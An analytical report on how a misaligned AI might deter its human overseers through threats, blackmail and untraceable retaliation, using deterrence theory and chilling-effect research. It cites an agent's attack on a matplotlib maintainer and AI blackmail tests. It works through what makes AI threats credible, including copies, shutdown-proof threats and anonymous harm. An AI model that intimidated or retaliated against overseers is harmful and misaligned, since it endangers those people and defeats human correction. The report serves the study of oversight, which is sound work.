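# How a misaligned AI could gain power by deterring the people who oversee it

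## What it means to deter an overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of AI systems by people, usually with some authority to correct or stop them. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight should catch, among other things, a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. In most accounts of how such a system could gain power, it hides from its overseers or overpowers them. It could also deter them, which means that they know what it is doing and are able to stop it, but leave it alone because they expect to suffer for stopping it.

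To deter people is to keep them from acting by making them expect that acting would leave them worse off. Compellence is getting people to do something, or to undo what they have done, by threatening harm until they comply. One act can do both. In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it compellence. The attack was also a deterrent to any other maintainer who read it and became more hesitant to reject an agent's code.

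Deterrence can happen without anyone issuing a threat. People sometimes hold back from lawful speech or action because they fear punishment, exposure or disapproval, which is usually called a chilling effect. They often fear retaliation, which here means harm done to an overseer because of an act of oversight.

### Overseers and their four acts

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as one or more people supervising a system, in most cases with the power to change how it runs or what results from it. That covers the operator beside a factory robot and the official who signs off on an algorithm's recommendations. The definition is too narrow for a study of intimidation because it leaves out people like journalists, who can't shut a system down themselves but can still bring about the end of a dangerous product. In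 this report, an overseer is anyone who can constrain an AI system by what they notice, report, refuse or decide. This includes safety staff, outside evaluators, regulators, legislators, journalists, code reviewers and members of the public.

Overseers' work has four steps. Someone notices that a system is misbehaving and reports it to a person who can do something about it. That person, or a committee, decides whether to respond. Someone then intervenes, for example by withdrawing the system's permissions or shutting it down. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes the job similarly. Its overseers monitor a system, detect failures and flag bad outputs, and then take manual control, overwrite the output, stop the system, or call in others such as its developers.

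In a large organisation the four acts often fall to different people, and each act depends on the one before. Suppose that four people each do their part nine times in ten, independently. A problem then leads to intervention about 66 per cent of the time. If fear brings one of them down to three times in ten, that figure falls to about 22 per cent. So an organisation can employ mostly brave people and still fail to act. It is more likely to act when several people can each do the same job, since a report gets through if any one of them makes it.

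Reporting is probably the most exposed of the four to intimidation, because a report usually has an author and a date, whereas people often notice a problem without anyone else knowing. Intimidation can still affect noticing, though, because people who dread what they might have to report can look less hard.

### Deterrence and its neighbours

Suppose a code reviewer monitors an AI agent, and the agent has given itself access to a server it shouldn't use. It would be deception if the agent altered the access log so that she never found out, and persuasion if she read the log but the agent convinced her the access was harmless. It would be bribery if she saw the danger but was paid money to ignore it. If she tried to revoke the access and found that the agent had already removed her power to do so, the agent would have disabled the controls. It would be force if someone working for the agent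 physically kept her from the keyboard.

In a case of deterrence, the reviewer has read the log correctly and thinks the access is dangerous, and nobody has offered her anything to allow it. She could end it with one command, but she doesn't because she expects that her private messages would then be published online by the evening.

Deterrence is hardest to distinguish from persuasion. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) say that incentives change the external reality a person responds to, while persuasion changes the person's beliefs about a reality that stays fixed. They concede that blackmail falls partly in between, since its framing may also change beliefs. A bluff certainly changes them. If the agent never had the reviewer's messages, only her beliefs about her situation have changed, yet she still keeps quiet. It still seems right to call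 this deterrence, because her false belief is about what will happen to her, and she is correct about the system itself.

Defences such as tamper-proof logs, clearer explanations of what a system is doing, and training in spotting manipulation help an overseer understand what is happening, but they do very little for an overseer who already understands and is afraid to act.

### Which condition of oversight a threat attacks

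Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they give four conditions for it to work. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which an overseer whose only control is a broken stop button lacks. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. All of this comes in degrees. On this account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

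Ditz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, say that coercion attacks self-control because an outside force determines what the overseer does. They say that bribery attacks fitting intentions because self-interest replaces the overseer's original goal.

This is convincing for a threat of immediate violence, but less so for the milder, slower fears that keep people quiet at work. The code reviewer can still decide to revoke the agent's access, and would follow through if she did, so her self-control is intact by Sterz and colleagues' definition. They also distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, from options that are real but unattractive. The threat has made revoking access unattractive, but it is still a real option. The reviewer still wants to reduce the risk, but now she also wants to protect herself, and Sterz and colleagues say that conflicting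 interests can spoil an overseer's intentions. Seen this way, a penalty for speaking is much like a payment for silence. Some threats are surely grave enough to take away self-control, but there is no sharp line between them and milder ones.

On this account, an overseer with a conflict of interest is morally responsible for what follows, while one who has lost self-control is not. The label also affects the remedy. Organisations already know how to deal with conflicts of interest. They can remove the personal stake, for example by protecting the overseer from retaliation, or give the decision to someone who has no stake in it.

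Pressure on overseers can damage the other conditions too. Sterz and colleagues note that exhaustion weakens self-control and epistemic access, and that severe time pressure can even take away an overseer's causal power, if the chance to override a system passes before the overseer can act. An overseer who wrongly believes that a report would change nothing also lacks some epistemic access, because knowing the situation includes knowing what one's own intervention would do.

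### The reporting condition

A rule of thumb brings these pressures together. An overseer acts when

pV > c + qL

where p is the chance that acting makes a difference, V is how much that difference is worth to the overseer, c is the effort that acting takes, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss if retaliation comes. The left side is the expected benefit of acting and the right side its expected cost. This is a simplification, and the numbers that follow are invented; they show how the rule behaves and measure nothing.

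Suppose p is 0.2, V is 100, c is 5, q is 0.1 and L is 100. The expected benefit of acting is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the expected cost is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. The overseer acts because the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by 5.

| Change | pV | c + qL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | Acts |
| q doubles to 0.2 | 20 | 25 | Stays silent |
| p halves to 0.1 | 10 | 15 | Stays silent |
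| c rises to 11 | 20 | 21 | Stays silent |

When q or L rises, overseers become afraid and censor themselves or, if the harm reaches them through the internet, go offline. A rise in c wears them down because the forms are longer, the queue of alerts never empties, and each report takes another evening. When p falls, they give up because they think reporting is futile, though they may be neither frightened nor tired. All three look the same from outside because no report arrives, so an organisation could easily treat the wrong cause. For example, a promise of legal protection does not help a reviewer who has 400 alerts to read before Friday.

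Each change in the table could be smaller and still silence the overseer. With the other numbers held at their starting values, the overseer falls silent once q reaches 0.15, c reaches 10, or p drops to 0.15. Even smaller changes can be enough in combination. The overseer still acts if only p falls to 0.18, only c rises to 6, or only q rises to 0.12. If all three change together, the two sides are equal at 18, and the overseer no longer has a reason to act. In real life, it might then be impossible to tell which pressure caused the silence.

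The rule also covers the other ways of getting around an overseer. Persuasion lowers V by convincing the overseer that the problem is minor. A bribe adds to the cost of acting, because the overseer would forgo the payment, and in the starting case a payment worth 5 would be enough. Disabling the controls reduces the real p to zero, whatever the overseer believes. If deception succeeds, the overseer never has a decision to weigh.

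The rule depends on the overseer's own estimate of each quantity. A reputation for retaliation, or even a rumour of it, can therefore keep people quiet for a long time without further harm to anyone. Good news also affects these estimates. For example, an overseer who learns that the last three reports led to changes has reason to raise p.

Burdens that no adversary imposed can also deter overseers. Sterz and colleagues describe overseers who have to file a report whenever they overrule a system. Whoever introduced this requirement presumably wanted more careful oversight, but overseers who think they could not explain their decision well may let an output stand that they would otherwise have changed.

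V may include benefits to a great many people, whereas c and L fall mainly on the person who makes the report. Overseers who counted only their own gain would hardly ever act, so the rule assumes that they care somewhat about the public good.

Real people depart from this rule in several ways. Some report because they think it is their duty, and would do so even if p were close to zero. Others feel far more dread than q warrants. Intimidation can create more opposition than it suppresses if it makes people angry or convinces them that the matter must be serious. The estimates of p and q also depend on how many others are speaking up, so one overseer's choice affects the next one's. The rule counts only the harm that acting adds, so people who expect to suffer whatever they do gain nothing by keeping quiet. This is why theories of threats emphasize assurance, the promise not to harm those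 who comply.

### The idea in writing on AI risk

Coercion has for some years been on lists of what a misaligned AI might do. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report first made public in 2021, names payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for such a system to obtain human labour, and gives physical threats and blackmail as examples of coercion. He adds that threats of mass destruction could play a key part in a system's pursuit of other ends. People might also be unwilling to accept the losses involved in taking power back from an AI, he writes, for instance because it controls weapons that would make continued conflict extremely destructive. That is deterrence on the largest scale, but Carlsmith says he will not analyse such scenarios in depth.

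Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), lists blackmail and threats among the ways AI systems could recruit human allies or win the cooperation of political leaders and chief executives. He also imagines the systems building a headquarters that people "would be hesitant to attack", as they hesitate to attack many small countries now. In his scenario, this hesitation is a stage on the way to humanity's "defeat", by which he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

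Answering a question at the end of his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Paul Christiano gave an example closer to ordinary oversight, in which a language model threatens to kill the family of the person about to give it a bad rating. He predicted that people would keep developing language models anyway, though he said he would love to be wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested for blackmail in a simulated workplace and reported how often models from several companies resorted to it.

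Most of these passages describe compellence, in which the AI wants something from the people it threatens, such as labour, servers or an alliance. Deterrence only requires its targets to keep doing nothing, and it has received less attention. The security analysis by Ditz and colleagues also focuses on compellence. It considers bribery and coercion as ways for malicious actors to make oversight staff perform prohibited operations, and it proposes checking the logs for traces of those operations. An overseer who only fails to object may leave no trace there. When the threat comes from an AI agent itself, the analysis gives the examples of stolen credentials, altered logs and limits on what the staff can do.

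Two longer works cover related subjects but not deterrence itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems, because machines become the more competitive choice in nearly every role. This process doesn't depend on anyone being afraid. Levy and colleagues come closer to the subject by examining how an AI could lead the people responsible for its development, containment, oversight and governance into bad decisions. They cover only persuasion and exclude incentives, which they say work by different mechanisms and would need different experiments and monitoring.

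## What makes a threat work

Most of the theory of threats dates from the Cold War, when American strategists wanted to know how a government could convince an opponent that it would fight a war it clearly wanted to avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling did much of this work in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote mainly about nuclear powers, but he also used examples involving landlords, blackmailers and his own children.

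### What the target has to believe

Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. Force works even against weeds and floods, because it doesn't depend on what its target wants. Coercion works only on a target who has something to lose and would rather give way than lose it. The target has to understand which behaviour will lead to the harm, believe that the harm can and will follow, and believe that complying will prevent it.

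A threat has no effect unless its target understands it. According to Schelling, British and American diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, that his country faced ruin unless he became more reasonable about its oil, but they could not tell whether he had understood.

Convincing the target that the harm will follow is usually harder. Carrying out a threat tends to harm the threatener too, and by then the target has already done what the threat was meant to prevent. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a bomb-maker walks freely past the London police with a detonator in his hand. He explains that his explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them. Governments can't easily acquire that sort of character, so Schelling recommends commitment, which means giving up options in advance.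 An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who knows this has no hope of frightening it into doing so.

A threat also needs an assurance, which is easy to forget. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the target believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Schelling says he tried vague threats of anger on his children, and one child ruined the effect by pointing out that he was already angry.

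Assurance fits into the reporting condition with one change. Let q₁ be the chance of harm if the overseer acts and q₀ the chance of harm if she keeps quiet. She then acts when

pV > c + (q₁ − q₀)L

In the earlier example, pV starts at 20, c at 5 and L at 100. If a threat makes q₁ 0.4 and q₀ 0.05, her expected loss from acting is 5 + 35 = 40, which is more than pV, so she keeps quiet. A far more dangerous threatener might raise q₁ to 0.9, but if she expects it to harm her anyway and puts q₀ at 0.8, her expected loss from acting is only 5 + 10 = 15, so she acts even though this threatener is more frightening.

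### Why deterrence is easier than compellence

In Schelling's example, one driver parks across a road, and anyone who approaches must decide whether to crash. Another driver wants the parked car to move, and has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent a collision. The second driver's threat is harder to arrange and more dangerous to begin. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance, and the driver making it has to specify how much compliance is enough.

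A deterrent assurance is also easier to believe. Each day that the target stays back and nothing happens, the threatener has kept the promise. Someone who demands a mile of territory can't show in the same way that they won't demand a second. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem.

An AI agent that wants a reviewer to leave its permissions alone therefore has an easier task than one that wants new permissions by Friday. But if the organisation makes permissions lapse by default, the agent loses them when the reviewer does nothing, so it would have to compel her to renew them.

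### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat that one *may* do something drastic is usually weak, because it admits that one still has a choice. Schelling found an exception when the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows is hard to believe. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over whether he means it to or not.

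Schelling applied this to nuclear crises. Soviet aggression raised tension, which put forces on alert and made an accidental war more likely. Soviet leaders who doubted that Washington would ever choose war still had reason to fear an accidental one. He writes that this kind of threat can exist without anyone intending it. A crisis that passes quietly doesn't discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game safe.

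Similarly, if developers can't predict what an AI agent will do when someone tries to revoke its access, an overseer may be afraid to try, even though the agent has threatened nobody. The comparison is imperfect because an accident in Schelling's cases would hurt both sides, while an unpredictable agent may endanger only the overseer. People may also learn to avoid the agent, as they would any other hazard.

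### Goliath's curse

According to Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, strong states that try to coerce others succeed only a third of the time. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that targets resist because yielding once would give them a reputation for yielding, which invites more demands. A challenger could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate how much the target stands to lose by yielding, and so offer too little.

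Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses Finland in 1939 as an example of a threat that failed even though the state making it was powerful and willing to fight. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, so he demanded a naval base, several islands and a new border. Finland refused, although it was much weaker. According to Sechser, the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more than Stalin had first demanded.

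In the later work, Sechser adds that stronger coercers are tempted to ask for too much. In his model, a coercer demands a share of something the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight for the whole of it, and both suffer damage whoever wins. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and each side has an even chance of winning. The coercer knows only that the target would suffer between 0 and 40 in damage, with every value equally likely. If the coercer would suffer 20 in damage, its best demand is 60, which the target refuses one time in four. If it would suffer none, its best demand is 70, which the target refuses half the time.

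Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), give a simpler explanation for the resistance, which is that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does and so sees nothing to gain by yielding. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to respond to a hypothetical dispute with China, and varied China's power and its record of restraint. More power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Because the respondents were not under threat themselves, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

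However, fighting uses up resources, and Treisman (2004) shows that a state facing many possible threats may do better to appease one challenger and save its resources for the others. An individual overseer, with one career and limited savings, may be in a similar position.

Sechser's puzzle also concerns compellent threats, which are meant to make the target act, and a threat meant only to keep an overseer silent requires less of her. Even so, an overseer who hides one breach can expect pressure to hide the next, and the system can now also threaten to reveal that she hid the first.

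### Silver or lead

A threat can also be combined with a payment. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that can use both on a public official. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", a question that Colombian drug cartels put to judges. In the model, "lead" covers lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence.

In the model's first stage, people decide whether to apply for public office. Each could earn a private wage equal to their ability, so they apply only if office is worth at least that much to them. The most able applicant gets the job. In the second stage, the group asks the new official for a favour.

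Granting the favour costs the official an amount M, which stands for a bad conscience, the effort of keeping the secret or the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe B and threatens a punishment T. With a wage of W, an official who accepts ends up with W + B − M, and one who refuses ends up with W − T. Accepting is at least as good when

B ≥ M − T

so each unit of threat saves the group a unit of bribe. Some officials can't accept, perhaps because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them. The group punishes them, and this is the only time it has to pay for its threats.

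Suppose W is 50, M is 10, and a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x². These figures are also invented, but they fit the model's assumptions.

| Situation | Threat (T) | Bribe (B) | Smallest favour worth pursuing | Value of office to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Threats too, and one official in five can't accept | 8 | 2 | 20 | 42 |
| Threats too, and half of officials can't accept | 5 | 5 | 50 | 45 |

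When the group can only bribe, it has to compensate the official in full for the wrongdoing, so holding office is still worth 50. When it can also threaten, it pays just enough to make accepting no worse than being punished. Office is then worth only 42, even to an official who gives in, so people with abilities between 42 and 50 no longer apply. Favours too small to justify a bribe alone become worth pursuing, and more groups try to influence officials. If half of the officials can't accept, the group has to carry out more punishments, so it threatens less and pursues only favours worth at least 50.

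*Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption and suffered more criminal violence, which gives some support for treating bribes and threats as substitutes.

The model implies that a known risk of threats could harm AI oversight before anyone was threatened, because capable people would choose other work. However, it assumes that threats are credible and that everyone fears punishment equally. In practice, some of those who still applied for oversight jobs would be unusually brave, and others might already expect to give in.

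### How an AI system meets the conditions

A language model should be able to make its demand understood easily, since it can explain to each overseer, in her own language, what it wants and what she stands to lose. Schelling adds that a coercer has to know what the target values and fears. An assistant that reads someone's messages may well know this. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model found the material for its threat in company email.

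An AI system also has some advantages in making its threats believable. Many copies can run at once, so it could pursue many overseers at the same time, and stopping one copy would not stop the others. Each act of retaliation might take very little effort. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, easier punishment leads to stronger threats, more frequent corruption and less able officials.

Schelling observes that willingness to hurt someone depends partly on how much that person can do in return. A misaligned AI has no body to injure or imprison, so most of what deters a human blackmailer would not apply to it. Automation may also make its threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them.

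But a message that takes no effort to send is poor evidence that the sender will act on it, and people already ignore most of the extortion emails they get. There is also little sign that language models are good at coercing each other. Payne had three models, since replaced by newer ones, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. People with families and careers may respond differently to threats.

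The assurance that compliance will prevent the harm is probably the weakest part of an AI system's threat. A system can't easily prove that it has deleted a damaging file, or that no other copy of the system will use it. Its developer may retrain or replace it, and the new version might not keep the old one's promises. The system also has no history of sparing people who complied, and would struggle to acquire one. Cebul and colleagues recommend that powerful coercers build a reputation for restraint, but people who give in to blackmail usually keep quiet about it, so the public would hear mainly about broken promises.

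Greater capability could weaken an AI's threats, since it makes further demands more likely. An overseer has little to gain from a system's promise to leave her alone if she thinks it might eventually endanger everyone, including her, but she may find the same promise quite attractive if she thinks the system is just a badly behaved software agent that will be obsolete within months. This problem affects deterrent threats less than compellent ones, because each week that passes without incident gives the overseer some reason to think that her silence is working.

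### The attribution dilemma

A threat deters only someone who notices it, and an overseer who notices it has learned that the system is dangerous. Before the threat, she may have had only an odd log entry that her colleagues could explain away. The threat gives her much better evidence and gives them a reason to switch the system off. Human blackmailers also incriminate themselves, but the police have to find them and a court has to convict them. An AI system's operators could stop it within minutes if they control the computers it runs on.

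In the reporting condition, a threat raises q, the chance of retaliation, but can also raise p. Suppose it raises q from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other starting values stay the same. The overseer's expected loss from acting then rises from 15 to 55, and she keeps quiet. But if the threat helps her convince her colleagues, p rises too, and she has reason to report once it passes 0.55. If switching the system off would also halve the risk of retaliation, her expected loss is only 30, and she reports once p passes 0.3.

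Whether a threat works depends largely on whether the harm could still happen after a shutdown. Conrad's bomb-maker is safe because arresting him would set off the bomb. An AI system's threat survives a shutdown only if another copy, a human accomplice or a process already under way would carry it out. A threat from one copy gives the developer a reason to stop them all, which limits how much copies help. Copies on computers the developer does not control are a more serious problem.

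Overseers may also ignore a threatening message sent in an AI agent's name because it could have come from a user, a prankster or a colleague running a test. The same doubt protects the system, because overseers don't want to shut down the wrong one. If the system proved its identity to make the threat more believable, it would also give overseers evidence that it was responsible.

The dilemma is less severe when exposure doesn't lead to shutdown. An organisation may rely on a system so heavily that it looks for reasons to keep the system running, or an overseer may be unable to report a threat without revealing the secret the threat depends on.

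An organisation that promises to switch off any system that intimidates its staff is making a deterrent threat of its own, and small violations can gradually weaken such a commitment. Schelling describes a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child first dips his feet in, then stands in the water, then wades, and no single step seems to deserve punishment. An organisation faces the same problem as the child's parent when an AI agent makes a remark that may or may not be a threat. Schelling suggests that it can help to have a reputation for sometimes reacting when it isn't necessary.

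### Harm that nobody can trace

A system might escape the dilemma by never making a threat. Suppose people who criticise it tend to run into trouble afterwards, such as ugly rumours or anonymous complaints to their employers, and nobody can show why. Deterrence requires people to know which act brings on the harm, but they can know this without knowing who inflicts it. Schelling's account of accidental war is similar, since the danger he describes depends on Soviet behaviour but doesn't require anyone to decide to start a war.

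Uncertainty about the source can make an attack more effective. Dal Bó and colleagues note that a media or legal attack on an official could backfire, because people may take it as a sign that the official is honest. But if the accusation might have come from a legitimate source, it remains effective as long as the public doesn't know where it really came from.

One objection is that any pattern clear enough to frighten overseers would also alert investigators. Suppose one in ten people in this line of work has such trouble in an ordinary year, but three in ten of those who report on a certain system do. If ten people report, about three will have trouble, and at the ordinary rate there would be a 7 per cent chance of three or more cases. If fifty report, about fifteen will have trouble, which would almost never happen by chance at the ordinary rate.

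But people need less evidence to become afraid than an organisation needs to shut down a system. The overseer in the starting case reaches the silencing value of q, 0.15, if she sees a one-in-four chance that the rumour is true and reporting raises the risk from 10 to 30 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. Few organisations would switch off a valuable system on a one-in-four suspicion, and they would still have to work out which system to switch off. Untraceable harm could therefore keep people quiet for some time before anyone had enough evidence to act. An organisation could shorten that time by investigating at the first rumours.

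However, such harm is a crude way to influence people. It can hardly compel anyone to do something specific, because the system would have to say what it wants. It also has to fall mainly on people who acted, because those who are harmed despite keeping quiet learn that silence doesn't protect them. And it gives overseers only a vague idea of what they must not do, so cautious ones may avoid the whole subject.

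## Self-censorship without an explicit threat

People also stay silent when nobody has threatened them and they know of no one who was harmed for speaking. American lawyers became interested in this in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court struck down several anti-communist laws partly because they discouraged lawful speech. More recently, researchers have looked for the same effect in people who learn that a government or company may be watching them online.

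The two main explanations for self-censorship without an explicit threat are that people weigh the risk of punishment and that they do what they think everyone else would do. An organisation that wants its overseers to speak up needs to know which is right, because a promise of legal protection may do little for people who stay silent because they think their colleagues would.

### Fear of legal error

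*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gives the first explanation. Legal rules are imprecise and courts make mistakes, so people who speak lawfully still run some risk of punishment. Even if they win in court, they may have to pay for a lawyer. A rational person takes both into account and sometimes keeps quiet. Schauer objects only to the loss of lawful speech, since laws are supposed to discourage unlawful speech.

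The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which concerned an Alabama libel law that required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that such critics might hold back even true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

This fits the reporting condition well. Suppose a safety researcher wants to tell a regulator about a dangerous system, and her contract has a confidentiality clause that probably doesn't apply. As before, pV is 20 and c is 5. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her employer will sue. Defending the case would cost her 40 whatever the outcome, and losing it would cost another 200. If she has a 10 per cent chance of losing, her expected legal cost is 0.2 × (40 + 0.1 × 200) = 12. Her total expected cost is 17,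 which is less than pV, so she reports. If the clause is vaguer and she has a 30 per cent chance of losing, her expected legal cost rises to 20 and her total to 25, so she keeps quiet.

She may keep quiet even if she is certain to win a lawsuit. If the chance of being sued is 40 per cent, her expected cost for the defence alone is 16, which brings her total expected cost to 21. Clearer rules wouldn't help her in that case, but an offer to pay her lawyer would.

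### Following the norm

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar at York University, thinks people calculate much less than this. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) cites research showing that people often don't know what the law says, and a review of criminology that put the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". Penney proposes that when people are unsure how to act, or think someone may be watching, they do what they believe others would do in their place.

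Penney draws on a long line of psychology experiments. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but an optical illusion made it seem to move. People who judged alone gave varying answers, but when they sat in groups of three and answered aloud, they tended to agree. They kept to the group's answer when they later judged alone, so politeness can't fully explain the agreement.

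According to Penney, people conform, often without noticing, partly because they want to be right and treat other people's behaviour as evidence, and partly because they want to avoid disapproval. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he named four factors that strengthen chilling effects: observation, uncertainty, how personal the threat is, and how much power the threatening party has. These factors are central to his book, *Chilling Effects* (2025).

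Conformity changes what people say as well as how much they say. Penney argues that conformity can increase abuse on a social media platform where abuse is normal. Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) also argues, in an abstract on LexBlog, that fearful speakers often express themselves differently instead of saying less. An overseer might file her report on time but call a dangerous failure a "minor anomaly" because her colleagues write that way, and counting reports would not reveal the problem.

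Penney's case for conformity is stronger than his case against deterrence. Much of the research he cites is about whether punishment prevents crime, and people who commit crimes are probably less cautious than people deciding whether to say something lawful. He accepts that deterrence still matters when surveillance or enforcement targets particular people, and he told Hendrix that research had weakened deterrence theory but not fully discredited it.

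### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations in at least four situations. The last two rows of the table are inferences from the accounts, not predictions that Schauer or Penney makes.

| Situation | If people calculate (Schauer) | If people conform (Penney) |
|---|---|---|
| A vague law about speech | People avoid lawful speech that comes near it | The effect is weak, because few people know the law and some read it in their own favour |
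| Surveillance with no legal penalty | Nothing changes | People avoid whatever might look unusual |
| Surveillance in a group where most people speak up | People speak less if speaking is legally risky | People speak more |
| An offer to pay speakers' legal costs | People speak more | Little changes until others start to speak |

The difference is smaller if the consequences of speaking include more than legal ones. Chen (2026), in a *Book review* of Penney's work, compares the chilling effect to a bus stop where people queue although no rule requires it, and where anyone who pushes in may be scolded. People can weigh a scolding like any other consequence, so disapproval belongs in L in the reporting condition. Other people's behaviour can also affect p and V, since an overseer whose colleagues all ignore an alert may conclude that it is harmless or that nobody would act on her report.

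So the reporting condition can accommodate much of Penney's theory, but it doesn't cover people who conform without thinking, because it describes a decision and some overseers never make one. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the overseers who see a problem consider reporting it, and 60 per cent of those go ahead. Then 30 per cent report. If better legal protection persuades 90 per cent of those who consider it, the figure rises to 45 per cent. More protection could not raise it above 50 per cent, because the share who report can't exceed the share who consider reporting. Getting 80 per cent to consider reporting, with no new protection, would raise the figure to 48 per cent.

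An organisation could look for this limit by asking people who stayed silent what they had feared. Some would name a risk, while others might say they hadn't thought of reporting, though people are not always good at explaining their own behaviour.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The leaks let researchers compare what people read and searched for before and after they learned of the surveillance.

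*Chilling Effects*, a 2016 paper by Penney, examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects that might make readers worry about surveillance. Penney chose 48 articles, such as those on dirty bombs and Al Qaeda, using a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Respondents to a separate survey confirmed that these subjects raised privacy concerns. The articles had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were 19.5 per cent lower after the leaks than before.

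A simple comparison of averages can mislead if traffic was already changing, so Penney fitted separate trends to the months before and after the leaks, leaving out the article on Hamas as an outlier. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month. In June 2013 they dropped suddenly by about 694,000, or 25 per cent, and then kept falling. Penney's 2022 article gives the later fall as about 67,500 a month, but its table lists that number as the *change* in the trend, which would make the fall about 26,000 a month. *Chilling Effects* (2016), an announcement by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney is a fellow, puts the overall drop at nearly 30 per cent.

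Other things could have reduced interest in terrorism. For example, the Boston Marathon was bombed in April 2013, so some of the later decline may have been a return to normal. To account for this, Penney looked at three other groups of articles that were less likely to worry readers, and found no significant drop in any of them.

However, his statistical model fitted only the group of 34 articles about infrastructure, not the 25 about security or the 26 most popular articles. For the popular articles it estimated a drop of 1.7 million views, but with so much uncertainty that the true change could have been zero. The infrastructure articles are a useful comparison because their traffic hardly changed in June 2013, but this comparison can't rule out a change that affected only articles about terrorism.

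Better evidence is that traffic fell most for the articles that raised the greatest privacy concerns, which a general loss of interest in terrorism would not obviously explain. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also studied Google searches in 41 countries and found that searches for terms likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 4 per cent after the leaks. This is much smaller than the drop on Wikipedia, though the two studies used different terms and measured different things.

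Penney told Hendrix that he and the legal scholar Danielle Citron had since found a chilling effect in Google searches and Wikipedia traffic after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Finding the effect a second time makes it less likely that the 2013 result was a coincidence.

These studies are good evidence that people hold back without receiving a threat, but they don't show why. Penney argues that Schauer's theory can't explain the Wikipedia result, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and no newspaper reported arrests for it. His argument works against a narrow version of the theory, in which people fear only punishment by a court. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove had already widened the theory to include the fear that someone might misuse personal information. Penney himself told Hendrix that people may avoid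 sensitive material in case it puts them on a list, which is a calculation about risk.

### Experiments and surveys

Traffic figures can't show who stopped reading or why, but in an experiment, researchers can control who is reminded of surveillance. In a 2016 study based on Facebook, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some participants terms of agreement warning that their online activities could be monitored. The warning made people less willing to give their political opinions if they believed most others disagreed with them, a pattern researchers call the spiral of silence.

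Penney's theory would predict this, since people in the majority already conform and have nothing to hide. But people with unpopular opinions may also think they have more to fear from whoever is watching. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the popularity of an opinion while keeping the risk of expressing it the same.

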